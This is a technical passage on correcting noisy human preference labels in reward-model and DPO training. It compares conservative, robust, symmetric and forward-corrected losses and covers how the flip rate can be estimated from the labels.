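c₊ = [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ₊ − ρ₊ℓ₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

The formula for c₋ is the same with the signs exchanged. When both rates equal ε, the corrected loss for a recorded label is

[(1 − ε) × (loss on the recorded label) − ε × (loss on the opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε).

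Suppose a model gives the positive class a probability of 0.9. Its logarithmic loss is 0.105 if the label is positive and 2.303 if it is negative. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.627 and 3.035. If the example is truly positive, 80% of its labels will be positive, and the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, the loss on the clean label. The negative loss offsets the large penalty for disagreeing with a flipped label.

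In 2017, Giorgio Patrini and colleagues described two corrections that work for any number of classes. One of them, backward correction, multiplies the list of losses by the inverse of the transition matrix. For two classes, this is the same as the calculation above, and *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* equates the two methods.

Forward correction adjusts the model's prediction for label noise and leaves the loss unchanged. If the model gives the positive class probability p, the recorded label should be positive with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and the ordinary logarithmic loss compares this probability with the recorded labels. The expected loss is smallest when this probability matches the true frequency of positive labels, which happens when p is the clean probability. Backward correction matches the clean loss on average at every prediction, while forward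 correction shares only its minimizer, which is enough to recover the clean probability given plenty of data.

Both need the flip rate. A symmetric loss does not. Let z be the margin, meaning the model's score in favour of the recorded label, so that z is negative when the model disagrees with the label. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every z. Uniform flips then turn the average loss into

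(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

Suppose a loss function's values for a preference label and its opposite always sum to a constant K. If labels are flipped at random at a fixed rate below one half, the noise multiplies the expected loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the same model still has the lowest loss. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), where z is how much higher the model scores the response labeled as preferred, has this property with K = 1. The logarithmic loss doesn't, because it grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the opposite label.

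### A pair as the thing to classify

To apply these methods to preferences, we can treat the prompt and its two responses as the input and the winner's position as the class. The model's score for the pair is the difference between the two responses' rewards, or in DPO the difference between their values of β log(π/π₀). Training on preferences is then two-class classification in which swapping the responses flips both the class and the sign of the score.

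*Learning from Noisy Similar and Dissimilar Data* (Dan, Bao and Sugiyama, 2020) corrects labels that record only whether two examples belong to the same class. Unlike a preference label, such a label stays the same when the examples are swapped. The method expresses each label's probability as a mixture of the underlying class probabilities, collects the coefficients in a matrix, and inverts it, as in backward correction. The paper also gives a condition under which the corrected loss stays convex, so that training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The logarithmic and squared losses meet this condition when the noise is uniform. For a large language model, the guarantee covers only the loss as a function of the score, because the network that produces the score is not convex.

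An influential early paper on learning from human comparisons already used a noise correction. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%, and the predicted probability of a label becomes

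0.05 + 0.9 × σ(difference in reward).

This is forward correction with ε = 0.05. Christiano and colleagues added the adjustment because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of an error approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, whereas people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Without the adjustment, one misclick on a pair with a reward difference of 10 produces a loss of about 10, and the model can reduce that loss only by shrinking a difference it estimated correctly. With the adjustment, the loss on any one label cannot exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.

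*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the earlier paper gives no reason for choosing 10%. The 2022 paper used the same formula but fitted the share of random answers by cross-validation.

### The conservative and robust losses

Write L(winner, loser) for the DPO loss on a recorded pair. In 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed a variant for noisy labels called conservative DPO:

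(1 − ε)L(winner, loser) + εL(loser, winner).

It is a form of label smoothing, an older technique that replaces a hard label with a soft one to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it can also be derived as an upper bound on the forward-corrected loss. They then propose robust DPO, which applies the two-class correction of Natarajan and colleagues to pairs (Natarajan is an author of both papers):

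[(1 − ε)L(winner, loser) − εL(loser, winner)] / (1 − 2ε).

The derivation carries over directly to preference pairs. If the recorded winner is the true one, which has probability 1 − ε, the numerator of the corrected loss is (1 − ε)L(true winner, true loser) − εL(true loser, true winner). If the label was flipped, which has probability ε, the two losses swap places. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the true order a coefficient of (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε and the reversed order a coefficient of −(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε) = 0. After dividing by 1 − 2ε, the expected corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels.

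With a plus sign, the reversed order doesn't cancel. For a pair with noisy preference Q, the average conservative loss is smallest at a preference of

ε + (1 − 2ε)Q,

which is the formula for adding noise, applied to labels that already contain it. In the running example of P = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, ordinary DPO settles at 0.68, and conservative DPO settles at 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.608. The preference has moved further from the truth. In general, conservative DPO shrinks the distance from 1/2 by (1 − 2ε)², compared with 1 − 2ε for DPO with no correction.

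Conservative DPO still has a sensible rationale. If every pair has one right answer and nothing else is known about it, the recorded winner is the true winner with probability 1 − ε, which is the preference the loss assigns to a pair seen only once. This can limit overfitting when a large model memorises single labels, because ordinary DPO then drives the margin on each of them towards infinity, while conservative DPO stops at a finite value. But conservative DPO is biased when the model pools many similar pairs, as the statistical analysis assumes, because the pooled labels already reflect the flips.

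The logarithmic loss makes the contrast easy to see, because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

conservative: ℓ(z) + εz

robust: ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

The conservative loss adds a penalty to the standard loss in proportion to the model's margin in favour of the recorded winner. The robust loss instead subtracts a term proportional to that margin, which at ε = 0.2 is one third per unit of margin.

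That bonus changes how strongly each label affects training. In the running example, ordinary DPO moves the model from 0.8 to 0.68 because each of the 68 labels for y has a weight of 0.2 and each of the 32 for y′ has a weight of 0.8. The robust loss adds 0.333 to each weight. The total weights become 68 × 0.533 and 32 × 1.133, both about 36.3, so the model stays at 0.8.

Robust DPO thus pushes the model harder towards every label, including the flipped ones. It does not detect which labels are wrong, and relies on the correct ones outnumbering them. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped label pushes the model in the wrong direction more strongly than it would under DPO. Another danger in practice is that the loss on a memorised label falls without limit, because the bonus keeps growing with the margin. The guarantee concerns averages over many labels, so it offers little assurance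 for a model that was trained on each pair once and fits it exactly.

Chowdhury and colleagues apply the same correction beyond DPO, to separately trained reward models, losses that don't use the logarithm, and rankings of more than two responses. They assume ε is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

Some later papers print the wrong formula for robust DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the conservative loss, with its plus sign, under the name rDPO, the usual abbreviation for robust DPO. The relation it then proves between its own method and "rDPO" is therefore a relation to conservative DPO. The appendix of *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the divisor 1 − 2ε but also has a plus where the minus should be, so its formula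 is the conservative loss multiplied by a constant and is minimized by the same policy. The code may not have the same error as the printed formula, but anyone comparing results for robust DPO should check the sign. A quick test is whether the loss can go below zero, which is possible with the correct loss but not with the conservative one.

### Errors that favour one position

An annotator who tends to pick whichever response comes first will seldom mislabel a pair when the first response is better, but often will when the second is. In classification, modeling these errors requires two flip rates, one for each class. Liang and colleagues argued briefly that preference data need only one. Nishimori and colleagues later proved this and based a training method, SymPO, on the result.

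Let ε₁ be the flip rate when the truly preferred response is listed first, and ε₂ the rate when it is listed second. Swapping the two responses in a record reverses the model's score and the label together, so the loss doesn't change. One can therefore swap a random half of the records without affecting the loss of any model. After the swap, the true winner is equally likely to be in either place, and the overall flip rate is the same for both:

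s·ε₁ + (1 − s)·ε₂,

where s is the share of records that originally had the true winner first. In the paper's illustration, s is 0.8, no label flips when the first response is better, and half of the labels flip when the second is. The result is a uniform rate of 0.1.

The proof assumes that the model's score changes sign when the responses are swapped, which holds for reward differences and DPO. Both flip rates must be below one half, and they may depend only on the position of the true winner, not on the content of the responses.

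For the noise to be uniform on each individual pair, annotators must also see the two responses in random order. This condition is easy to miss in the proof because it averages the flip rates over all pairs. Suppose response A always comes first and 40 of 100 annotators prefer it. If no votes for the first response flip but 40% of votes for the second do, A keeps its 40 votes and gains 24 of B's 60, so it wins by 64 to 36. Swapping the order in the stored records afterwards doesn't change these totals. If the labelling tool shuffles the order for each annotator, A gets 64% of the votes when it comes first and 24% when it comes second. Its average is 44%, the same as under uniform noise with a rate of 0.2, so B correctly wins.

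Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an annotator who always favours GPT-4 over an older model, regardless of the quality of the answers. Their result doesn't cover this annotator, because the annotator prefers GPT-4's response in either position, and the flip rate is 1 on pairs where the older model did better.

When the conditions hold, a symmetric loss removes the need to know ε. SymPO replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a symmetric one, either the sigmoid loss or the ramp loss. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data covering every pair, the resulting reward ranks the responses correctly. They also prove that training on a correctly ranked reward raises the model's average true reward. The higher a response's learned reward, the more likely the penalised solution makes it relative to the starting model, so the truly better responses gain the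 most.

The theorem guarantees a model better than the starting one, which is much weaker than guaranteeing the best one. Symmetric losses don't recover the size of a preference, as Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge. With clean labels and P = 0.8, the average sigmoid loss is 0.2 + 0.6/(1 + exp(z)), which keeps falling as the reward difference z grows. The same happens for any P above 1/2. Unless something else stops it first, training therefore increases the reward difference without limit, both for a pair that splits annotators 51 to 49 and for a pair on which they all agree.

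### Correcting the prediction, and guessing the noise too high

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, take a different route to a corrected loss. They ask what reward difference an ordinary model would learn from noisy labels, express it in terms of the clean difference Δ, and substitute that expression into the ordinary loss. The result is

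−log [(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

The method is called URM when Δ comes from a reward model and UDPO when it comes from DPO. Its formula is equivalent to forward correction. Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε gives ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), so the two losses differ only by a constant. Forward correction with ε = 0.05 is the adjustment that Christiano and colleagues made in 2017.

Chowdhury and colleagues had also written down this loss, but rejected it along with the conservative one because both are biased, in the sense that their average over the flips differs from the clean loss. That is correct, but the forward-corrected loss still has its minimum at P, while the conservative loss has its minimum at the wrong preference. In this field's papers, "unbiased" can refer to either the value of a loss or the location of its minimum, so it's worth checking which is meant.

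Robust DPO and UDPO have the same target but treat suspicious labels in opposite ways. A label the model strongly disagrees with gets the largest gradient weight under robust DPO and almost none under UDPO. At ε = 0.2, the UDPO weight peaks at one third, when the model leans slightly against the label, and falls on both sides. This protects a good model from flipped labels but slows the correction of a bad one, because a correct label has little effect on a pair the model confidently ranks the wrong way. Wang and colleagues' variant, α-UDPO, rescales the loss so that the largest weight is 1, which avoids having to raise the learning rate.

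Their most useful claim for a developer is that overestimating the flip rate ε does no harm. They prove that the loss still leads to the unbiased solution if the true rate is anywhere between zero and the assumed one. They extend this to instance-dependent noise, where it would be enough to assume a rate at least as high as the highest flip rate of any pair.

The proof assumes that the clean preference is exactly 1, meaning that everyone would choose the same response in each pair if nobody made mistakes. Under that assumption, the claim is right. For example, if the true flip rate is 0.2, then 80% of the labels favour the better response. With the loss set to a flip rate of 0.3, matching those labels would require a clean preference of (0.8 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.25. A preference can't exceed 1, so the estimate is 1, which is correct. A synthetic demonstration in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language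 Models with Noisy Preferences*, with a single pair and flip rates of 0.2 and 0.4, makes the same assumption, but the paper's lay summary states the claim without it.

When people really differ, overestimating the noise rate exaggerates the majority's preference but doesn't change which response is favoured. In the running example, any assumed rate of 0.32 or more turns the true preference of 0.8 into an estimate of 1. At an assumed rate of 0.4, any split more uneven than 60 to 40 becomes unanimous, and a split of 55 to 45 becomes 75 to 25.

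A symmetric loss behaves the same way because, as the assumed noise rate approaches one half, *a* approaches 1 and the loss of Wang and colleagues becomes proportional to the sigmoid loss. Raising the assumed rate therefore gradually changes the loss from ordinary DPO to SymPO.

Robust DPO handles an overestimate of ε less well than the loss of Wang and colleagues. When the implied preference exceeds 1, robust DPO's average loss has no minimum, and training keeps widening the margin at a steady rate. The loss of Wang and colleagues also drives the model towards certainty, but its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. Because ε is rarely known with confidence, this is some reason to prefer their loss.

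### The price in data

Correction magnifies random error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). Because random error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, offsetting this increase takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the squared factor for robust DPO by comparing how many pairs their bounds require with and without noise. The bounds assume a simplified model, whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features, and a starting model that produces varied enough responses.

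| Flip rate ε | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 100 times |

A task that needs 10,000 clean comparisons needs about 28,000 at a flip rate of 0.2, and 250,000 at 0.4, to reach the same accuracy. If more careful annotation halves the flip rate from 0.4 to 0.2, a developer needs only about a ninth as many labels, and could pay annotators several times as much per comparison and still save money.

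For a single pair, these factors are minimums. An estimate of P from n noisy labels has variance Q(1 − Q)/[n(1 − 2ε)²], compared with P(1 − P)/n for clean labels. Flips bring Q closer to 1/2, where Q(1 − Q) is largest. At ε = 0.2, matching the variance of clean labels takes 2.8 times as many labels for a pair with P = 0.5, 3.8 times as many for P = 0.8, and about 46 times as many for P = 0.99. Near-unanimous pairs need the largest increase because their clean labels hardly vary, so almost all the randomness in their noisy labels comes from the flips.

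With too little data, correction can make the estimate worse. For the pair with P = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the uncorrected frequency is off by 0.12 on average, however many labels there are. The corrected estimate is right on average but varies more, so its root-mean-square error is larger until there are about 27 labels. At ε = 0.4, the break-even point is about 103 labels. A trained model pools information across similar pairs, so it doesn't need 27 labels for every pair, but it does need the equivalent from related pairs. When P is close to 1/2, flips barely shift the frequency, so correction adds variance for almost no gain.

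Changing the loss does not remove the need for more data when labels are noisy. Chowdhury and colleagues note that dropping the divisor 1 − 2ε keeps the variance of their loss bounded at any flip rate without moving the minimum. But this also multiplies the difference in loss between good and bad models by 1 − 2ε, so telling them apart takes just as much data as before. Symmetric losses and forward correction don't avoid the problem either, because they learn from the same labels, which contain limited information about P.

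### Where preferences differ from classes

Research on noisy labels usually assumes that each example has one right class, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. The goal is then to choose the more probable class. Flipping labels uniformly at a rate below one half never changes which class is more probable, so with unlimited data even an uncorrected classifier makes the right choices. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption about preferences when they set the clean preference to 1, and describe this as standard practice.

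Preference training tries to learn a probability, so its exact value matters, not just whether it is above or below 1/2. If P = 0.8 for a pair, people choose one response 80% of the time, and there is no single correct label to restore. This probability also affects what the trained model writes, because the penalised solution multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by exp(reward difference/β). The reward difference is the log-odds of the preference, so for P = 0.8 the multiplier is (0.8/0.2)^(1/β), or 4^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the value Nishimori and colleagues used for their language models, the multiplier is 4^10, or about one million.

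Suppose people prefer y to y′ with P = 0.8, but the starting model is 1,000 times more likely to write y′. The preference multiplies the odds of y by 4¹⁰, or about a million, which is enough to outweigh the starting model's bias toward y′. A modest error in the learned preference can eliminate most of this increase. The table shows the preference each loss would learn with ε = 0.2 and unlimited data, and how often the model would then write y if these were the only two responses.

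| Loss | Loss on one label with margin z | Preference learned | Share of outputs that are y |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | ℓ(z) | 0.8 | 99.9% |
| DPO on noisy labels | ℓ(z) | 0.68 | 65% |
| Conservative DPO | ℓ(z) + εz | 0.608 | 7% |
| Robust DPO | ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε) | 0.8 | 99.9% |
| UDPO (forward correction) | −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)] | 0.8 | 99.9% |
| SymPO with the sigmoid loss | 1/(1 + exp(z)) | 1 | 100% |

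All six scores rank y above y′, so a classifier with any of them would be equally accurate, yet the models range from almost never writing y to always writing it. If the starting model had given both responses the same probability, y would make up nearly 99% or more of the outputs in every row. The size of the preference therefore matters most when the starting model gives y′ a higher probability than y.

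SymPO looks harmless here because near-certainty is the right outcome. It would be the wrong outcome if the preference for y were 0.55, meaning that 45 people in 100 didn't share it. The correct multiplier would then be (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7, so a starting model that favours y′ by 1,000 to 1 should still write y′ more than 99% of the time. An unlimited reward difference would make it write y every time.

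Recovering the correct strength of each preference also keeps the preferences consistent with one another. If the clean preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, robust DPO and UDPO with the right ε recover that structure, even though flips can break it in the noisy labels. A loss that recovers only the ranking is enough to determine that A beats B and B beats C, but not whether a response that is slightly better on one criterion should lose to one that is much better on another.

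## Theory: when the original preference can be determined

The corrected losses either assume the flip rate ε is known or, like SymPO, don't recover how strong the preferences are. Developers seldom know ε, so they would have to learn it from the same noisy labels. They can do so only if the original preference function P is identifiable, meaning that no other preference function could have produced the noisy preference function Q.

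### Uniform noise at an unknown rate

If the most one-sided pair in a dataset has an observed preference of 0.68, the same pair read in the opposite order has 0.32, and all observed preferences lie between these two values. The inverse formula P = (Q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) then gives a valid set of preferences for every ε from 0 to 0.32.

| Assumed ε | Preference on the most one-sided pair | Factor by which training multiplies the odds, at β = 0.1 |
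|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 16,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 million |
| 0.32 | 1 | no limit |

Each row fits the labels perfectly, however many there are, yet the rows lead to very different models.

Each solution also has a mirror image. With ε = 0.8, the formula turns 0.68 into 0.2, which means that people prefer the other response and most labels are wrong. To exclude the mirror image, we have to assume that ε is below one half. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) imposes a similar condition, that a majority of labels are correct on average. With this mild assumption, the labels determine which response people favour in every pair, but not by how much.

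### What an assumed shape reveals

The Bradley–Terry model can supply the missing information. Flips break its rule that reward gaps add up, and the size of the mismatch depends on ε, as the earlier example with three responses showed. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the clean preference is 0.731 for a reward gap of 1 and 0.881 for a gap of 2. With ε = 0.1, flips change the observed preferences to 0.685 and 0.805.

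If we assume these labels contain no noise, their log-odds are 0.776 for A against B, 0.776 for B against C, and 1.416 for A against C. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 1.552. We can repeat the calculation with different flip rates to find the rate at which this mismatch disappears.

| Assumed ε | A–B gap plus B–C gap | A–C gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.552 | 1.416 |
| 0.05 | 1.746 | 1.647 |
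| 0.1 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.15 | 2.350 | 2.669 |

Only the true rate makes the gaps add up, and it also returns the original rewards. A general formula gives the same answer without trial and error. Let a, b and c be the distances of the three observed preferences from 1/2, with c for the best response against the worst. Flips shrink all three distances by the factor 1 − 2ε, and the addition rule for logistic curves then gives

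(1 − 2ε)² = 4abc/(a + b − c).

Here a = b = 0.185 and c = 0.305, so the right-hand side is 0.64 and ε is 0.1. Any three responses with different rewards are enough to determine ε, as long as the clean preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly and the noise is uniform.

The mismatch is small, so it is hard to detect. From the two neighbouring pairs, a noiseless Bradley–Terry model would predict 0.825 for A against C, and the observed value is 0.805. This difference reaches two standard errors with about 3,300 labels on each of the three pairs. If the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, it takes about 160,000 labels per pair, and if they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, about 2.3 billion. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so flips flatten it there in the same way that smaller rewards would. A model trained on many prompts can pool evidence from many triples, but close comparisons contribute almost no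 evidence.

Pairs of responses with a wide reward gap are the most useful for estimating the flip rate. If the rewards of two responses differ by 10, nobody who is paying attention picks the worse one, so an observed preference of 0.9 for the better one suggests a flip rate of 0.1.

### When the assumed curve is wrong

The mismatch shows that the labels don't fit a noiseless Bradley–Terry model. Some labels may have been flipped, or people's choices may never have followed the logistic curve, which is the model's link function and turns a reward difference into a choice probability. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, point out that the logistic link is popular largely because it is easy to work with. Statisticians have also used the probit model, based on the normal distribution, and the Cauchy, Weibull and complementary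 log-log models. There is still debate about which of them describes people best.

Suppose people choose according to the Cauchy curve and make no labelling errors. Reward gaps of 1 and 2 then give preferences of 0.75 and 0.852. The formula for three responses assumes the logistic curve, so it gives a flip rate of 11%. Correcting for these nonexistent errors raises the preference of 0.75 to 0.82. If people choose according to the probit curve instead, the formula underestimates the flip rate. It gives −2% when there are no errors, so a real flip rate of 2% would produce an estimate close to zero.

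Argument alone can't resolve the ambiguity, because adding label flips to a logistic curve produces another rising curve. A population without errors could follow that curve exactly within the range of rewards that a dataset covers. The two explanations can be distinguished only at extreme reward gaps, where hesitation should vanish but misclicks should persist.

Zhang and Ying's own method, ZSPO, avoids the link function by using only the sign of the difference in value between two versions of the model. It alters the current model slightly, has people compare batches of outputs from the two versions, and moves towards the version that wins. Flipping labels uniformly at a rate below one half doesn't change the sign of the difference, so the method still works. Zhang and Ying prove that it converges to a stationary policy, roughly one that no small change would improve. It needs fresh comparisons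 throughout training, so it can't repair an existing dataset.

Noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences, not even which option a person prefers, without assumptions about the noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) describe this in *Time Will Tell* as well known but rarely stated in economics. By the preferred option they mean the one with the higher utility on average, and a person may choose the other one more often. For example, suppose x's utility minus y's is +1 on 80% of occasions and −9 on the other 20%. The person chooses x 80% of the time, yet y is better by 1 on average. This can't happen with symmetric noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

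Alós-Ferrer and colleagues address this by recording how long each choice takes. People decide faster when the difference between the options is large, so in this example the rare choices of y would be quick. They prove that x's average utility is at least as high as y's if, for every time limit, people choose x within that limit at least as often as they choose y. This requires no assumption about the shape of the noise. The test also works under uniform label flips, provided that flipped choices take as long as the others, because flips multiply x's lead at every time limit by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. But it recovers only the direction of a preference, and it does not reveal the flip rate.

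### Pairs whose answer is certain

If P = 1 for some pair, its observed preference is 1 − ε, so we can calculate the flip rate ε directly from it. Researchers who study noisy labels call such an example an anchor point, and *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) reviews their work.

A developer can plant anchor points, for example by pairing a correct sum with an incorrect one. If the flip rate ε is 0.1, 400 labels on such pairs would estimate it to within about 0.03. This is probably the easiest way to measure ε instead of assuming it, but it measures the flip rate on easy questions. Annotators who always notice a wrong sum may still miss a wrong claim about drug interactions, in which case the planted pairs would underestimate the flip rate for the rest of the dataset.

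Without planted pairs, one can assume that the dataset contains some near-certain pairs and look for them. The largest observed preference is then 1 − ε, which gives ε = 0.32 in the first example. But if the most one-sided pair really has P = 0.8, the true ε is 0.2. In general, this estimate exceeds the true ε by (1 − 2ε) times the share of people who hold the minority preference on that pair.

Blanchard and colleagues studied the weakest assumption of this kind, which they call mutual irreducibility. The records can be sorted by their true labels into two groups, those where the first response wins and those where the second wins. The groups are mutually irreducible if no part of either group has the same mix of pairs as the whole of the other. This condition fails when P never exceeds 0.8. Even the pairs that most favour the second response then appear in the first group a quarter as often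 as in the second, so one could split off 25% of the first group with the same mix of pairs as the second. Blanchard and colleagues prove that mutual irreducibility holds exactly when the clean probability comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, so it doesn't require any pair on which everyone agrees.

They also prove that for any two different noisy groups, exactly one explanation satisfies both this condition and the one about correct majorities. Among all explanations that fit, this one has the most noise and the greatest separation between the classes. For observed preferences between 0.32 and 0.68, it is therefore the last row of the first table, with ε = 0.32.

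Since such an explanation always exists, no preference dataset can contradict the assumption. The method also attributes as much disagreement as possible to error. This was reasonable in the application that motivated the work, telling neutrons from gamma rays in a detector, because each particle is one or the other, but people who disagree about a joke may all be reporting their preferences correctly.

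Blanchard and colleagues argue for their choice by listing four properties that a rule for removing noise should have: it should handle any pair of noisy groups, treat the two classes alike, respond smoothly to small changes in the noise, and return the same clean groups when someone adds a little noise to them. Only the mutually irreducible solution satisfies all four. The Bradley–Terry approach lacks the first property because it works only for data of one particular shape, but it lets us conclude that people disagree about even the clearest pair.

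Finding the extremes is also hard in practice. Blanchard and colleagues took pictures of the handwritten digits 3 and 8 and mislabelled 10% of one class and 25% of the other. When they estimated these rates from the largest and smallest fitted probabilities, they got 11% and 6%. The second estimate was too low because the fitted probabilities were too extreme, with about 30% of them above the highest true value. A method based on the trade-off between correct detections and false alarms gave 13% and 26%. Other groups had reported better results from the extremes when they fitted the probabilities in other ways. Language models trained on one label per pair are especially at risk of this failure. A model that has memorised its labels gives nearly all of them a probability close to 1, so the estimated flip rate falls to almost zero.

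### Several annotators per pair

In 1979, Dawid and Skene described a way to estimate the error rates of several annotators without knowing the true answers. Their model assumes that each item has one unobserved true answer, that each annotator has their own error rates, and that annotators err independently given the true answer. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

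Agreement rates show why this can work. If annotators 1 and 2 have error rates e₁ and e₂, they agree with a probability that satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

One such equation can't determine two error rates, but adding a third annotator gives three equations in three unknowns. Suppose the first and second annotators agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so the first annotator errs 10% of the time. By the same calculation, the second errs 20% of the time and the third 30%.

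*InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, reproduces a more general proof by Liu, Cheng and Zhang. It shows that three informative labels per item are enough to identify the error rates, even if these differ from item to item and depend on the true answer. Two labels are not enough in general, but they can be in simpler cases. For example, if everyone shares a single error rate, the agreement rate alone determines it, as shown earlier. The proof uses a theorem by Joseph Kruskal on splitting a table of joint frequencies into components.

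These results require errors to be independent. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) applies the same theorem to items with several labels each, and it also requires the noisy labels to be independent given the true label. Shared errors make labels agree more often, so the model overestimates how accurate the labels are.

The assumption of one true answer is even more harmful for preferences. When P = 0.8, two annotators who never err agree on 68% of pairs. Two annotators who have identical preferences and each err 20% of the time also agree on 68%. Because the Dawid–Skene model allows only one true answer, it treats the disagreement as error in both cases. Adding more annotators per pair gives a more precise estimate of Q but doesn't separate P from ε.

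Asking the same annotators twice adds information if each person's preference is stable and only the errors vary. How often people repeat their answer then depends only on the flip rate ε. If they repeat it 82% of the time, ε is 0.1, and a pooled preference of 0.74 is corrected to 0.8, which preserves the 20% minority who prefer the other answer. But if people really waver between two answers, this method counts their wavering as error.

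### Errors as rare outliers

The methods so far need either one flip rate or a few. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow a separate disturbance for every label and assume instead that most of the disturbances are zero. In their method, R3M, the probability of recorded label i is

σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δᵢ),

where δᵢ is zero for a sound label and may take any bounded value for a corrupted one. The training loss adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ| for each label, so the model uses a disturbance only where the rewards explain the label badly.

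The best δᵢ is the amount by which the model's margin in favour of the recorded winner falls short of log(1/λ − 1), or zero if the margin is not below that value. This caps each label's influence on the model at λ, whereas the ordinary loss allows up to 1.

This protects the model from isolated mistakes, but it treats a minority opinion the same way. For example, if a pair has P = 0.8 and the model pools 100 error-free labels on it, 80 votes favor the majority choice and 20 the other. At λ = 0.2, the two sides balance when the model's preference reaches 0.95, because the majority then pulls with 80 × 0.05 = 4 and the minority with 20 × 0.2 = 4.

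Bukharin and colleagues also prove a recovery theorem. It treats the reward of each combination of prompt and response as a separate number, with m such numbers in total, and requires the rewards and the disturbances to be bounded. If s of the n labels are corrupted, then with high probability

(squared error in the rewards) + (average squared error in the disturbances) ≤ (4/γ²) × (4s/n + C₀m/n),

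where γ and C₀ are constants and pairs that appear often in the data count for more. The second term is the usual cost of estimating m numbers from n labels. The first vanishes only if the corrupted share s/n shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. With 100,000 labels and 2,000 rewards to estimate, up to about 2,000 corrupted labels (2%) leave the error at the same order as with clean data. A constant flip rate of 10% leaves an error in the bound that no amount of data removes, and the relabelling by Yeh and colleagues contradicted a quarter of the original labels.

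The theorem also does not show that the disturbances help. It averages the loss over n labels and sets the penalty weight to 1/n, so a disturbance of size δ adds δ/n to the penalty. The same disturbance lowers the logarithmic loss on its label by less than δ, and so lowers the average loss by less than δ/n. The best choice is therefore δᵢ = 0 for every label, which makes R3M the same as ordinary maximum likelihood. The bound is correct, but uncorrected training satisfies it too. In their practical algorithm, Bukharin and colleagues weigh the penalty against the loss on a single label, so the disturbances do have an effect there.

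### A flip rate that varies freely

Instance-dependent noise is the hardest case because each pair can have its own flip rate, so different original preferences can produce the same labels. An observed preference of 0.68 on one pair is consistent with every row of the first table, and also with P = 0.3 and ε = 0.95. If each pair has a single flip rate, P can't be closer to 1/2 than the observed value, because flips never move a preference further from 1/2. This limit no longer holds if annotators err more often in one direction. For example, if people are evenly split but 36% of those who prefer the plain response mistakenly choose the polished one, the polished one gets 68% of the labels.

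The Bradley–Terry model no longer helps either. In the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the observed preferences were 0.685 for neighbouring responses and 0.805 for A against C. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 produce the same observed preferences if the flip rate is 0.26 on the two close pairs and 0.18 on the distant one. If anything, this explanation is more plausible than the true one, since people could well make more mistakes on close pairs.

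Methods for this kind of noise therefore add a restriction. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists several from earlier work, including a bound on the noise rates, noise that depends on parts of an item, and extra information about the transition matrix.

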